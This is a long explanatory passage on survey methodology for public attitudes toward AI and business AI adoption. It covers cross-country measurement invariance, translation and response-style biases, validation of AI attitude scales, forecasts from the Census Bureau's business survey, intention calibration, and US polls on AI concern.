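The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises when the construct rises by one. (In standardised units, this is the item's correlation with the factor.) The intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the construct, such as the extra half point that a mildly worded statement attracts from everyone. Invariance has three main levels, and each permits more comparisons than the one before:

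| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | Only the structure of the scale |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how much use rises with attitude |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Suppose nurses in both countries have identical attitudes, averaging 3, and every item has a loading of 1. If the intercepts are 0 at home and 0.4 abroad, the average scores will be 3.0 and 3.4, even though the nurses' attitudes don't differ. If each point of attitude goes with three more uses a week, an equation fitted to data from the home hospital would predict 1.2 too many uses for every nurse abroad. It would still rank those nurses correctly among themselves, because all their scores are too high by the same amount.

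Unequal loadings cause a different error. Suppose the loading is 1 at home but 0.5 abroad, and each extra point of attitude goes with three more uses a week in both places. One point on the foreign scale then represents two points of attitude, so it goes with six more uses a week, compared with three at home. A researcher could easily report this as a cultural difference when none exists.

To test for invariance, researchers fit one factor model to all the countries at once, force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the fit becomes at each step. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. By convention, the test fails if the CFI falls by more than 0.010.

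The test detects a bias only if the bias affects some items more than others, so it can miss one that distorts country rankings. If every intercept is 0.4 higher abroad and the loadings are all equal, the answers look exactly as they would if people abroad had more favourable attitudes. The model then attributes the difference to attitude, and the scale passes the test.

### Translation

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's nine-country survey shows how a few words can matter. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 1,000 people in each country about military AI and about the benefits and risks of AI in general. They wrote the questionnaire in German. Professional translators put it into English and then translated the English into the other languages, and independent linguists checked the results. Even so, two of the four statements about risk are stronger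 in German than in English. These are the average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| English statement | German statement | Germany | UK | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "is likely to cause" widespread job losses | AI "will" destroy many jobs | 4.49 | 5.36 | 5.47 |
| Unchecked AI "could pose" existential threats | It "will" be an existential threat | 5.03 | 5.60 | 5.65 |
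| We risk losing control over our lives | The same | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.31 |
| AI will let parties manipulate voters more successfully | The same | 5.11 | 5.28 | 5.33 |

On the two statements with different wording, the British averages are 0.87 and 0.57 points above the German ones. On the other two, they are 0.29 and 0.17 points higher. The French version uses the milder English wording, and its averages show the same pattern. Germans may worry less about jobs, and four statements are too few to be sure, but the word "will" in the German version probably explains part of their lower scores.

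A question can also be translated accurately but refer to something that differs between countries. One of the four benefits in the survey is that AI helps parties communicate with voters, which is a strange thing to ask about in China, where one party rules without competitive national elections. The survey also combined trust in the United States, China and Russia into one scale. Its alpha was between 0.73 and 0.78 in the six European countries but only 0.30 in China, so averaging the Chinese answers doesn't measure a single attitude. People in China rated their trust in their own country at 6.2 and in the United States at 3.2.

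People in different countries may understand the term "AI" differently. The polling company Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that people mostly took the term to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". A definition based on tasks that "usually require human thinking" confused more people than it helped, so Gallup chose one that names specific tools, with different examples in different countries. This should help people understand the question, but it also means that the wording of the question varies by country.

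### Habits of answering

The habit of agreeing with most statements may be more common in some countries than in others, and its effect on scores depends on the scale. If people in one country agreed with every statement 0.3 points more than their opinions warrant, their average on AIAS-4, which has only favourable items, would be 0.3 too high. On ATTARI-12, which has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items, the errors would cancel out. On the twenty GAAIS items, twelve of them favourable, the average would be 0.06 too high.

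This habit might also explain an unexpected result from Jungherr and colleagues. They expected people who see more risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but after they controlled for other opinions, those people were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity. But a person who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both risk and support, since the support scale has no reversed items.

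People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people are favourable to AI and 40% are unfavourable. On a five-point scale, people in one country answer 4 or 2, and people in the other answer 5 or 1. The averages are 3.2 and 3.4, and the shares who "strongly agree" are 0% and 60%. A pollster can avoid this problem by reporting the share who agree at all, which is 60% in both countries. That figure doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say.

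In the nine-country survey, Chinese scores for military AI had a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 1.46 in the UK. Chinese respondents may agree with one another more, or they may avoid the ends of the scale, and the standard deviation alone doesn't show which.

### Who answers

Online surveys miss people who are offline. This has little effect on the average in a country where few people are offline, but where many are, an online sample may consist mostly of educated city dwellers. If they score 3.8 on average and everyone else scores 3.2, and they make up 90% of the sample but only 50% of the population, the survey average would be 0.24 points too high. Weighting by age and sex would do little to correct this.

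The samples used to test scales are often less representative than those used in polls. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) recruited 644 people through social networks and asked them to pass on the link. About 65% had been to university, their average age was 33, and a fifth had some connection with computing. The sample for the Japanese version of the same scale came from a survey company and had an average age of 52. A difference between the two samples' average scores could reflect age as easily as nationality.

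Participants can also decline to give an opinion. In the nine-country survey, 28.5% of French answers about military AI were "cannot assess", compared with 6.6% of Chinese answers. People who rated none of the six military uses tended to see fewer benefits in AI, so leaving them out probably makes a country look more favourable than it is. If all the missing answers had averaged 4, the middle of the scale, the gap between China and France would be nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.4. Jungherr and colleagues filled in missing answers statistically for their main analysis, but many published rankings omit them.

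### Translated AI scales

Most researchers who study translated AI scales test them in one country at a time. Of the 51 studies of attitude scales that Olpak reviewed, only four were multinational, and 16 used samples from Türkiye alone. The existing scale that researchers adapted most often was GAAIS.

In *GAAIS-J*, one of the larger examples, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) surveyed 5,575 people with the Japanese GAAIS and kept the 3,689 who passed attention checks. The original structure of positive and negative items fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.884. The item "Organizations use AI unethically" loaded at only 0.17, so they removed it. They also let the errors of some similar items correlate, which allows two items to agree for reasons other than the attitude being measured. The final CFI was 0.943.

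Yamaguchi and colleagues think the item about unethical organisations failed because Japanese people trust institutions more than people in Western countries do. The Spanish results make this less convincing, because Arees and colleagues removed four items with low loadings, and the item numbers suggest that it was among them. It may just be a poor item, since someone can believe that companies misuse AI and still like the technology.

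Both teams improved the fit of their scale in their own sample, which made the two versions less alike. The Japanese scale now has 19 items and the Spanish one has 16. A researcher comparing the countries would at least have to use only the items that both versions kept. Neither team tested its answers against those of another country. Arees and colleagues tested invariance between men and women. Yamaguchi and colleagues did no test between groups, although they describe their scale as supporting international comparisons.

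The Chinese version of ATTARI-12 has a similar limitation. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, gave it to 920 students at one Chinese university. The scale reached scalar invariance between men and women. Constraining the intercepts to be equal between science students and those in the humanities and social sciences lowered the CFI by only 0.005, though another test detected a small difference. So a researcher can compare the men and women at that university with some confidence. But all the students read the same translation, so the result provides no evidence about whether a score of 3.6 in China means the same as a 3.6 in the United States.

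Li and colleagues found that the favourable and unfavourable items formed two separate factors, and suggest that Chinese students judge AI mainly by emotion. A simpler explanation is that people respond differently to negative wording, which seems to happen in the United States and Japan too. Stein and colleagues also needed a second factor for the unfavourable items in their American sample. In *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, a study of medical trainees, two factors again fitted better than one, with a CFI of 0.914 against 0.804.

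Measurement error could weaken correlations more in one country than in another. The whole scale's reliability (alpha) was 0.93 among the Americans and 0.79 among the Chinese students. That difference would affect correlations only slightly. A true correlation of 0.50 with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as 0.48 in the American sample and 0.44 in the Chinese one.

### Tests in several countries

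Jungherr and colleagues did test one of their scales across all nine countries. It asks how appropriate six military uses of AI are, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They tried treating support as one construct, and then as two, with separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses:

| Equal across countries | CFI, one factor | CFI, two factors |
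|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Loadings | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Loadings and intercepts | 0.965 | 0.977 |

Requiring equal loadings across the nine countries made almost no difference to the model's fit, so researchers can compare how support relates to other opinions in each country. Requiring equal intercepts as well, which is needed to compare averages, lowered the CFI by 0.015 in the one-factor version, which fails the usual test, and by 0.009 in the two-factor version, which just passes. Whether the averages are comparable therefore depends on whether researchers separate the two factors, even though these correlate at 0.96 and are practically the same. Jungherr and colleagues treat the national averages as approximate, which seems right.

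The CFI also doesn't show how many points the averages are off by. In a large sample, a scale could fail because of differences too small to affect any decision, or pass because a large bias raised every answer equally.

Scales do sometimes pass tests of invariance across countries. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) found scalar invariance between the United States and Singapore for a scale of digital media literacy, with model fit falling by 0.008 at the last step. But comparing two countries where many people speak English is an easier test than comparing nine countries with seven languages.

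A model's good fit to pooled answers is weaker evidence that scores mean the same in different countries. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* reports a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.995 for a model of answers from young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the UAE combined. This shows that the model describes the whole sample well, but to find out whether an answer means the same in Egypt as in the UAE, researchers have to fit the model to each country's answers separately and compare the results.

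### Acceptance models abroad

The main links in the technology acceptance model appear in many countries. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, a meta-analysis, found that perceived usefulness and ease of use were positively related to attitudes toward ChatGPT and intentions to use it. The strength of these links varied significantly with national culture, gender and how innovative a country is.

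The positive links are good evidence that the model isn't peculiar to American offices. But they connect opinions with other opinions or with intentions, not with recorded use. Arnulf and colleagues argue that answers about usefulness and intention agree partly because the statements mean similar things. If so, the agreement should remain when the statements are translated, and finding the same pattern in twenty languages would be weak evidence that ratings of usefulness predict use in any of them.

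The variation between countries is also hard to interpret. A meta-analysis combines separate studies, and those from a highly innovative country may have used different questionnaires or had more experienced or older participants. National culture could change how much usefulness matters to people, but it could also change how they answer questions about it, in which case the link would vary even if the behaviour didn't. To tell these two effects apart, researchers would need to establish metric invariance and then compare the link with logged use. Studies using UTAUT would need the same checks, because its social influence questions may mean something different where a nurse can't easily refuse her manager.

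### International league tables

The best-known comparisons between countries come from polls. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos poll of 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic.

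The exact ranks in such tables mean little, even without bias. If 32 countries were evenly spread between 40% and 80% on some question, each would be about 1.3 points from the next. With random samples of 1,000 people per country, the margin of error on the difference between two countries is about four points, or roughly three places in the ranking.

Bias in how people use a scale can be much larger than that. Its size is hard to measure, because each country usually appears in a survey only once, with its own language and habits. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which studied political attitudes in 155 countries, compared results from different survey programmes in the same country. Those results differed by up to 1.04 standard deviations, while repeated waves of one programme differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 on average. The 1.04 is the worst case, and the programmes may have sampled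 different people. Still, it would be unwise to compare one country's result from Ipsos with another's from a different pollster.

Some surveys ask people to compare their feelings about AI, while others ask about each feeling separately. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked which was stronger, concern or excitement, and found more people concerned than excited. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately and found almost equal numbers excited and nervous, and many people who were both. In Gallup's interviews, people objected to having to choose between hope and worry, and one woman in India described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup now asks about each feeling separately.

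Timing can matter too, since opinions of AI can change within a year. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, 16 begun in 2024 and eight in 2025. Countries surveyed later were not clearly more or less favourable. When only the 2024 samples were analysed, 87% of the estimated relationships kept the same sign, and many of those that reversed were probably close to zero to begin with. The paper adds that its checks "do not establish language invariance".

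### How much survives correction

Large gaps between countries can still be real despite all this. The nine-country survey allows a rough check because it asked about both the benefits and the risks of AI. A habit of agreeing would raise both scores, while a favourable view of AI should raise the benefit score and lower the risk score. Chinese respondents scored 0.99 points higher than French respondents on benefits and 0.87 points lower on risks, a pattern that a habit of agreeing can't produce.

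If the habit affects both scores equally, and favourable views lower perceived risk as much as they raise perceived benefit, the corrected gap is

(difference in benefits − difference in risks) / 2

For China and France, the corrected gap is (0.99 + 0.87)/2, or 0.93 points, almost as large as the original 0.99-point gap in benefits. Taiwan's lead over France shrinks more, from 0.75 to 0.53. The second assumption is doubtful, because people can see both great benefits and great risks, and the formula can't correct for politically cautious answers. But most of the difference between these countries on benefits probably doesn't come from some people being more in the habit of agreeing.

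Yang and Ma (2026) found a similar result in a much larger study, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, which reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists with 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The loadings were comparable but the intercepts weren't, so people with the same level of trust could score differently depending on where they lived. After the correction for this, 62 of the 68 changed rank, by a median of three places and by up to 15. Yet the old and new rankings correlated at 0.97, so the broad order hardly changed.

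Most of the change in rankings came from leaving out questions rather than from correcting for unequal intercepts. Yang and Ma could correct only two of the scale's four parts, so their new score left out half of the questions. Leaving those out without correcting anything changed the rank of 62 countries by a median of three places. Adding the correction then moved only 36 of them, by a median of one place, although one moved 11.

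Researchers disagree about what to conclude from results like these. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance? An overstated problem with misconceived causes*, argue that a scale can fail the test and still relate to other variables as it should. One of their reasons is that the items in some scales define the total, like goods in a shopping basket, and needn't reflect one underlying cause. A cost-of-living index can be useful even if the prices of bread and shoes don't rise together. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that this view of values lacks a sufficient theoretical argument and makes a scale harder to validate.

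The same disagreement continues in psychology. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, point out that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as hiring, where a biased test can keep someone from getting a job. Ranking countries has a different purpose, and they argue that it is enough for national scores to correlate with outside measures as expected. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agree that invariance shouldn't determine whether countries can be compared, but doubt that such correlations are enough.

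Their doubt seems justified for AI. If people in poorer countries agree more readily with survey statements, and AI use is growing faster there because it started from a lower level, national attitude scores would correlate with growth in use even with identical attitudes everywhere. An accurate ranking of countries by attitude can also differ from their ranking by use, as it did for the Italians, who were more optimistic but used AI less.

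### Remedies

Researchers who find unequal intercepts can still compare averages using *partial invariance*, in which they let the biased items have different intercepts and rely on the others for the comparison. For the four statements about risk, the British average is 0.48 points above the German one. Relying only on the two statements with matching wording reduces the gap to 0.23. The method works only if researchers choose the right items. Here the German wording is a reason to distrust two of the statements, but often researchers know only which items differ most, and those could be the accurate ones.

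*Alignment* suits comparisons of many countries. It lets each item have a different loading and intercept in each country, then finds the national averages that leave most items with small differences between countries and a few with large ones. It therefore assumes that most items work nearly the same way everywhere. It can fail, as it did for two of the four parts of the scale that Yang and Ma studied.

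Neither method can detect a bias that affects all items equally, because both look for items that disagree with the rest. *Anchoring vignettes* can detect such a bias. Everyone reads the same short description of a person, such as a nurse who uses AI for letters but checks every sentence, and rates how favourable she is to AI. If people abroad rate this nurse at 3.6 and people at home rate her at 3.2, they are probably using the scale differently, and a researcher can subtract the 0.4 from the foreign scores. That would remove the entire false difference between the two hospitals. The method assumes that people rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the nurse, and that the description means the same to everyone, so it too needs a good translation.

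Researchers can also compare scores with behaviour, which is the most useful check for forecasting. The owner of the two hospitals could check how attitude scores relate to logged use at each hospital. If nurses abroad use the tool less than nurses at home with the same scores, the owner can lower the forecast for them without knowing whether the cause is the translation, a habit of agreeing or a stricter manager. Logs from 100 nurses at the foreign hospital would be enough to estimate their average weekly use to within about one use, if the standard deviation is five.

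## Forecasting adoption from stated plans

To decide how many licences to buy, the owner of the two hospitals needs to know how many nurses will use the tool, but not which ones. Governments and AI companies often need only a total too, such as how many firms will adopt AI. A survey can forecast such a total well even if it is wrong about many individual nurses or firms.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

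Suppose 1,000 firms say whether they plan to use AI within six months, and a researcher later checks what they did:

| | Adopted | Did not adopt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to adopt | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Did not plan to | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The survey's forecast of 200 adopters has the total exactly right but is wrong about 200 individual firms. A forecast of no adopters would also be wrong about 200 firms, and its total would be 200 too low.

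The errors cancel because the number of firms that adopted without planning to equals the number that planned to and didn't. For this to happen, the error rates must differ between the two groups, and here they are 50% among firms that planned to adopt and 12.5% among the others. If a tenth of each group had done the opposite of what they said, 260 firms would have adopted, 60 more than forecast. When few firms plan to adopt a technology, errors that are equally common in both groups make the forecast too low.

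Errors don't cancel when something pushes many firms in the same direction, such as a software company adding AI to a program they all use. Hypothetical bias can also be a shared error of this kind. If individual errors average zero, the typical error in the forecast share for *n* firms is

s × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

where s is the typical size of one firm's error and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' errors. In the table, s is about 45 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total is 1.4 points with 1,000 firms and 0.3 with 20,000. If they correlate at only 0.01, it is 4.7 points with 1,000 firms and still 4.5 with 20,000. A larger survey would hardly help.

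Executives' forecasts for their own firms are informative but too extreme. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) compared executives' forecasts of sales growth with the same firms' results a year later. When two firms' forecasts differed by ten percentage points, their actual growth differed by only about five on average, and the result for employment was similar. The paper calls the forecasts accurate because the points on its graphs lie close to a line, but each point is an average of many firms with similar forecasts, so most of the individual firms' errors cancel out.

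They also found that growth in their American and British surveys rose and fell with national statistics over about a decade. This is good evidence that the surveys capture booms and recessions, but it can't show whether they measure average growth accurately, because the researchers had adjusted the survey figures to match the official average.

### Six months ahead in the Census survey

The longest test of plans to use AI comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups, whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they think they will use it in the next six months. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the expected rates with actual use six months later. Adoption first fell short of expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and more recently came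 close to them. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average error was within two percentage points, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

A two-point error is larger relative to adoption when fewer firms use AI. It is half of a 4% adoption rate but only a tenth of a 20% rate. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which covers the survey's first months of AI questions, found that 18.1% of firms in the information sector used AI but only 1.4% of construction firms did. A two-point error in construction would have been larger than the adoption rate.

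Some of the variation between industries may be sampling noise. Goldschlag, who analysed the survey for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, puts the standard errors for individual sectors at one to three points. If the expected and actual rates each have a standard error of two points, even a perfect forecast would appear off by about two points on average.

A forecast should also do better than one that requires no survey of plans, such as assuming that adoption won't change. The published figures allow a rough comparison for three periods:

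| Date of survey | Use then | Expected use | Later use | Error of expectations | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% (February 2024) | +0.9 points | −1.7 points |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% (September 2024) | +0.9 points | −0.3 points |
| Late 2025 | About 18% | Over 20% | Just over 21% (spring 2026) | About −1 point | About −3 points |

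The first two periods use figures from Bonney and colleagues, and the 5.7% follows from growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). The last period combines Allen's 18% with figures that TechInformed reports from Highfill and Samuels. Expectations were more accurate than the no-change forecast in the first and last periods but less accurate in the middle one. While adoption was low, the no-change forecast was also within two points of the actual rate, so that accuracy was easy to reach.

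Bonney and colleagues report that in the early data, 52% of the firms that expected to use AI were already using it, so part of the expected rate is a forecast of no change. It is harder to predict which other firms will start using AI and how many current users will stop.

Another simple method is to extend the recent trend. AI use rose by 1.7 percentage points in the five months to February 2024. At that pace it would have reached about 7.8% by September, which was two points too high and worse than either of the other forecasts. Firms' expectations also did better than a trend when adoption sped up in early 2025. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old path for about six more months. Extending the trend could not have predicted this change, though one turning point is limited evidence.

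The early shortfall may partly arise because the questions cover different lengths of time. A firm that tries AI in March and drops it in April has done what it expected to do "during the next six months", but it would not count as a user in a two-week period in June. The test also compares expectations with later reports rather than actual use, so a manager who doesn't know that staff use AI could wrongly answer no both times and appear to have forecast correctly.

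Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve. Firms may have become better at predicting how they will use AI, but the same pattern could arise without any learning if adoption had been slow, then fast, then moderate. More years of data would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What counts as adoption

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The reported rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. It had risen about four points over the previous year, so two months of growth at that pace would account for less than one point of the increase.

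The change affected some industries much more than others. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Professional services firms went from being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to being less than three times as likely.

Anyone who compared expectations from September 2025 with use in March 2026 would therefore find that adoption had far exceeded the forecast, even if no firm had changed what it did. Researchers can test forecasts only when the questions about expected and actual use share the same definition.

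Surveys with different units can also give very different rates at the same time. Allen compares three from the end of 2025:

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that use AI | Census Bureau survey of businesses |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey |
| 78% | Workers employed by firms that use AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives |

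All three kinds of figure can be correct at once. In an economy of ten firms, one might have 91 workers and the other nine one worker each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40 of its workers use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it and 91% work for a firm that has adopted it. Employment is also uneven in the United States, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

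Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main reason for the gaps, but they can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate only to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

Differences between the questions probably explain some of the rest. Executives saw a list of technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and could tick any that their firm used. The Census Bureau asked a single question about AI, and about one in ten respondents said they didn't know. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

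Whether a forecast should count firms equally or weight them by employment depends on its purpose. A company that sells one subscription per firm needs the share of firms that will adopt AI, while one that charges for each user needs something closer to the employment-weighted share. The headline figure in Yotzov and colleagues, that 69% of firms use AI, is easy to misread as a simple share of firms, because three of their four national surveys weight firms by employment.

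### Plans to adopt and expected effects

Firms also forecast how AI will affect them. This is harder than planning to adopt it, because the effects depend on customers, competitors and the technology as well as on the firm's own decisions.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's surveys suggest that firms can underestimate their adoption of AI and overestimate the layoffs it will cause. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), 40% of service firms in the New York region used AI, and 44% expected to within six months. A year later, its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reported that 61% did. If growth was steady, use would have passed 50% after six months, exceeding the 44% forecast. While 13% had expected to lay off workers because of AI, only 4% reported doing so.

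The result for layoffs is less certain than it looks because the two surveys asked about different periods. In August 2025 firms reported what they expected to do up to February 2026, and in August 2026 they reported what they had done since February. Neither survey would have counted a layoff that happened in November 2025. It would be surprising if most of the layoffs happened in the uncounted months, but the surveys can't rule it out.

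Executives and employees also disagree about what will happen. Yotzov and colleagues asked both groups how AI would affect their firms over the next three years:

| Expected effect | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Productivity | +2.3% | +0.9% |

Executives may know more about hiring plans, and employees more about how useful the tools are in daily work. The averages are also less precise than they look, because people chose from five categories and the researchers counted any change of more than 5% as 7.5%. Across all four countries, executives expected employment to fall by 0.7%, but counting those large changes as 10% would make the expected fall about 0.9%.

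The executives also predicted much larger effects than a forecast that assumed no change from recent years would. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firms in the previous three years, and they expected a productivity gain about five times as large as the one they had seen so far.

These executives' record of forecasting sales and employment doesn't show whether they are right about AI. In three years, a firm's payroll will show how many people it employs, but not how many it would have employed without AI. Past effects are also hard to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), financial executives said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in high-skill services and finance,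 and 0.4% in other sectors. The researchers think revenue may take time to catch up, but the executives may also have overestimated the gains.

### Weighting answers by past behaviour

In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster proposed asking people how likely they were to buy a product, instead of asking for a yes or no. His scale runs from 0 (practically no chance) to 10 (practically certain). Forecasts can then include the small chance that people who probably won't buy something will buy it after all, which matters because there are often many such people.

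Stated probabilities can be wrong too, so researchers can calibrate them. They find out what share of people who gave each answer in the past went on to act, and use those shares as weights:

forecast = sum of (number giving each answer × past fulfilment rate for that answer)

Suppose the hospitals ask 1,000 nurses whether they will use a new AI tool next month, and have fulfilment rates from an earlier tool:

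| Answer | Nurses | Past fulfilment rate | Expected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Probably | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Probably not | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Definitely not | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 315 |

Counting everyone who answered "definitely" or "probably" would give 500 users, while the calibrated forecast is 315. We can calibrate the forecast without knowing which nurses will change their minds.

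But the past rates may not apply to the new tool. Suppose nurses had to log in separately to the old tool, while the new one appears on the page where they write their notes. If the fulfilment rates rose to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, there would be 500 users. The simple count would be exactly right, and the calibrated forecast would be 185 too low.

Correcting for past error could also have made a forecast from the Census survey worse. In both of the first two periods, actual use was about 86% of expected use. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months. Applying the earlier ratio would have lowered the forecast to 7.7%, but Allen reports that adoption was in line with the original expectation by the end of June.

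*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (2007), by Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta, shows when calibration is likely to be needed most. Intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. Intentions were also a better guide to whether people would try a product than to total sales. AI tools are often new and change quickly, so fulfilment rates from even a year earlier may be out of date.

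National totals don't show what share of firms followed through on their plans. In the early Census data, about 6.5% of firms said they expected to use AI, 23% didn't know and 70.5% said no. The 5.7% that later used AI could have been 88% of the firms that said yes and none of the others. They could equally have been half of the firms that said yes, 8% of those that didn't know and just under 1% of those that said no. These two explanations would give different forecasts if the share of undecided firms changed.

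The Census Bureau could compare each firm's expectation with its later answers, since it surveys the same firms every 12 weeks for a year. The hospitals could pilot the new tool for a month with 25 nurses from each of the four answer groups. With the new fulfilment rates, the pilot would estimate the total number of users to within about 90, which is precise enough to show that 315 was much too low.

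## What opinion polls predict about political and consumer action

Americans are using AI more, and many worry about it. In March 2026, 51% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said they had used AI tools to research something, up from 37% eleven months earlier. The share who said they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. But in Pew Research Center's surveys, at least half of adults have been more concerned than excited about AI every year since 2023. People may be seriously concerned about AI even as they use it more.

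### "They use it, so they don't mean it"

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most Americans say that AI worries them.
2. Most Americans use AI.
3. People who were really worried wouldn't use it.
4. So most Americans don't mean what they say.

The first premise is true on most measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can be somewhat concerned about a possible disaster and still think it unlikely, so these 73% don't all expect one.

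The second premise is also true, and the people who worry largely overlap with the people who use AI. If 27% of adults aren't concerned about survival and 27% have never used AI, at least 46% are concerned and have used it. This is approximate because the two figures come from polls six months apart.

The third premise is the weak one. Using a chatbot to write a letter and wanting the government to regulate AI companies differ in both action and object, so by the principle of compatibility neither should predict the other well. Many people are optimistic about AI and also want it regulated. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Even if the 14% who didn't support the standards were all optimists, at least 59% of the optimists supported them. According to ScienceBlog's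 *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country also thought the government had regulated it too little.

There is a second problem with the premise, which is that one person's abstention changes almost nothing. Suppose AI is worth *b* a year to each user, and each user's use does harm *h* to everyone, for example by speeding up a dangerous race between companies. With N users, a purely self-interested person does best to use AI but vote to stop everyone using it whenever

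h < b < Nh

Suppose AI has 100 million users, is worth $200 a year to each, and each user does $0.000005 of harm a year to every person. A user who quits loses $200 of value and avoids a tiny fraction of a cent of harm. A ban would also take away the $200, but it would prevent $500 of harm to that user. Few people reason like this explicitly, and most proposed rules would still let them use AI. But the example shows that someone can use AI and worry about it without being confused or insincere.

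How people use AI is evidence against some of what they say about it. If a nurse says an AI tool is useless to her but opens it twenty times a day, we have good reason to doubt her. Her use is evidence of what the tool does for her, but it is very little evidence of what she thinks AI will do to jobs, elections or human survival.

### Agreement between polls

One poll can mislead because of its wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that each used a random sample of American adults and a different question, and found more people negative than positive in all five. The table shows Pew's result from that comparison alongside three other results from 2026. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence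 is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Poll | Subject | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% "more concerned than excited" | 9% "more excited than concerned" | 39%, nearly all equally concerned and excited |
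| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" | 8% "too slow" | 28%, nearly all "about right" |
| Quinnipiac, September | Effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm | 13% with no opinion |
| Annenberg, spring | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive | 41% |

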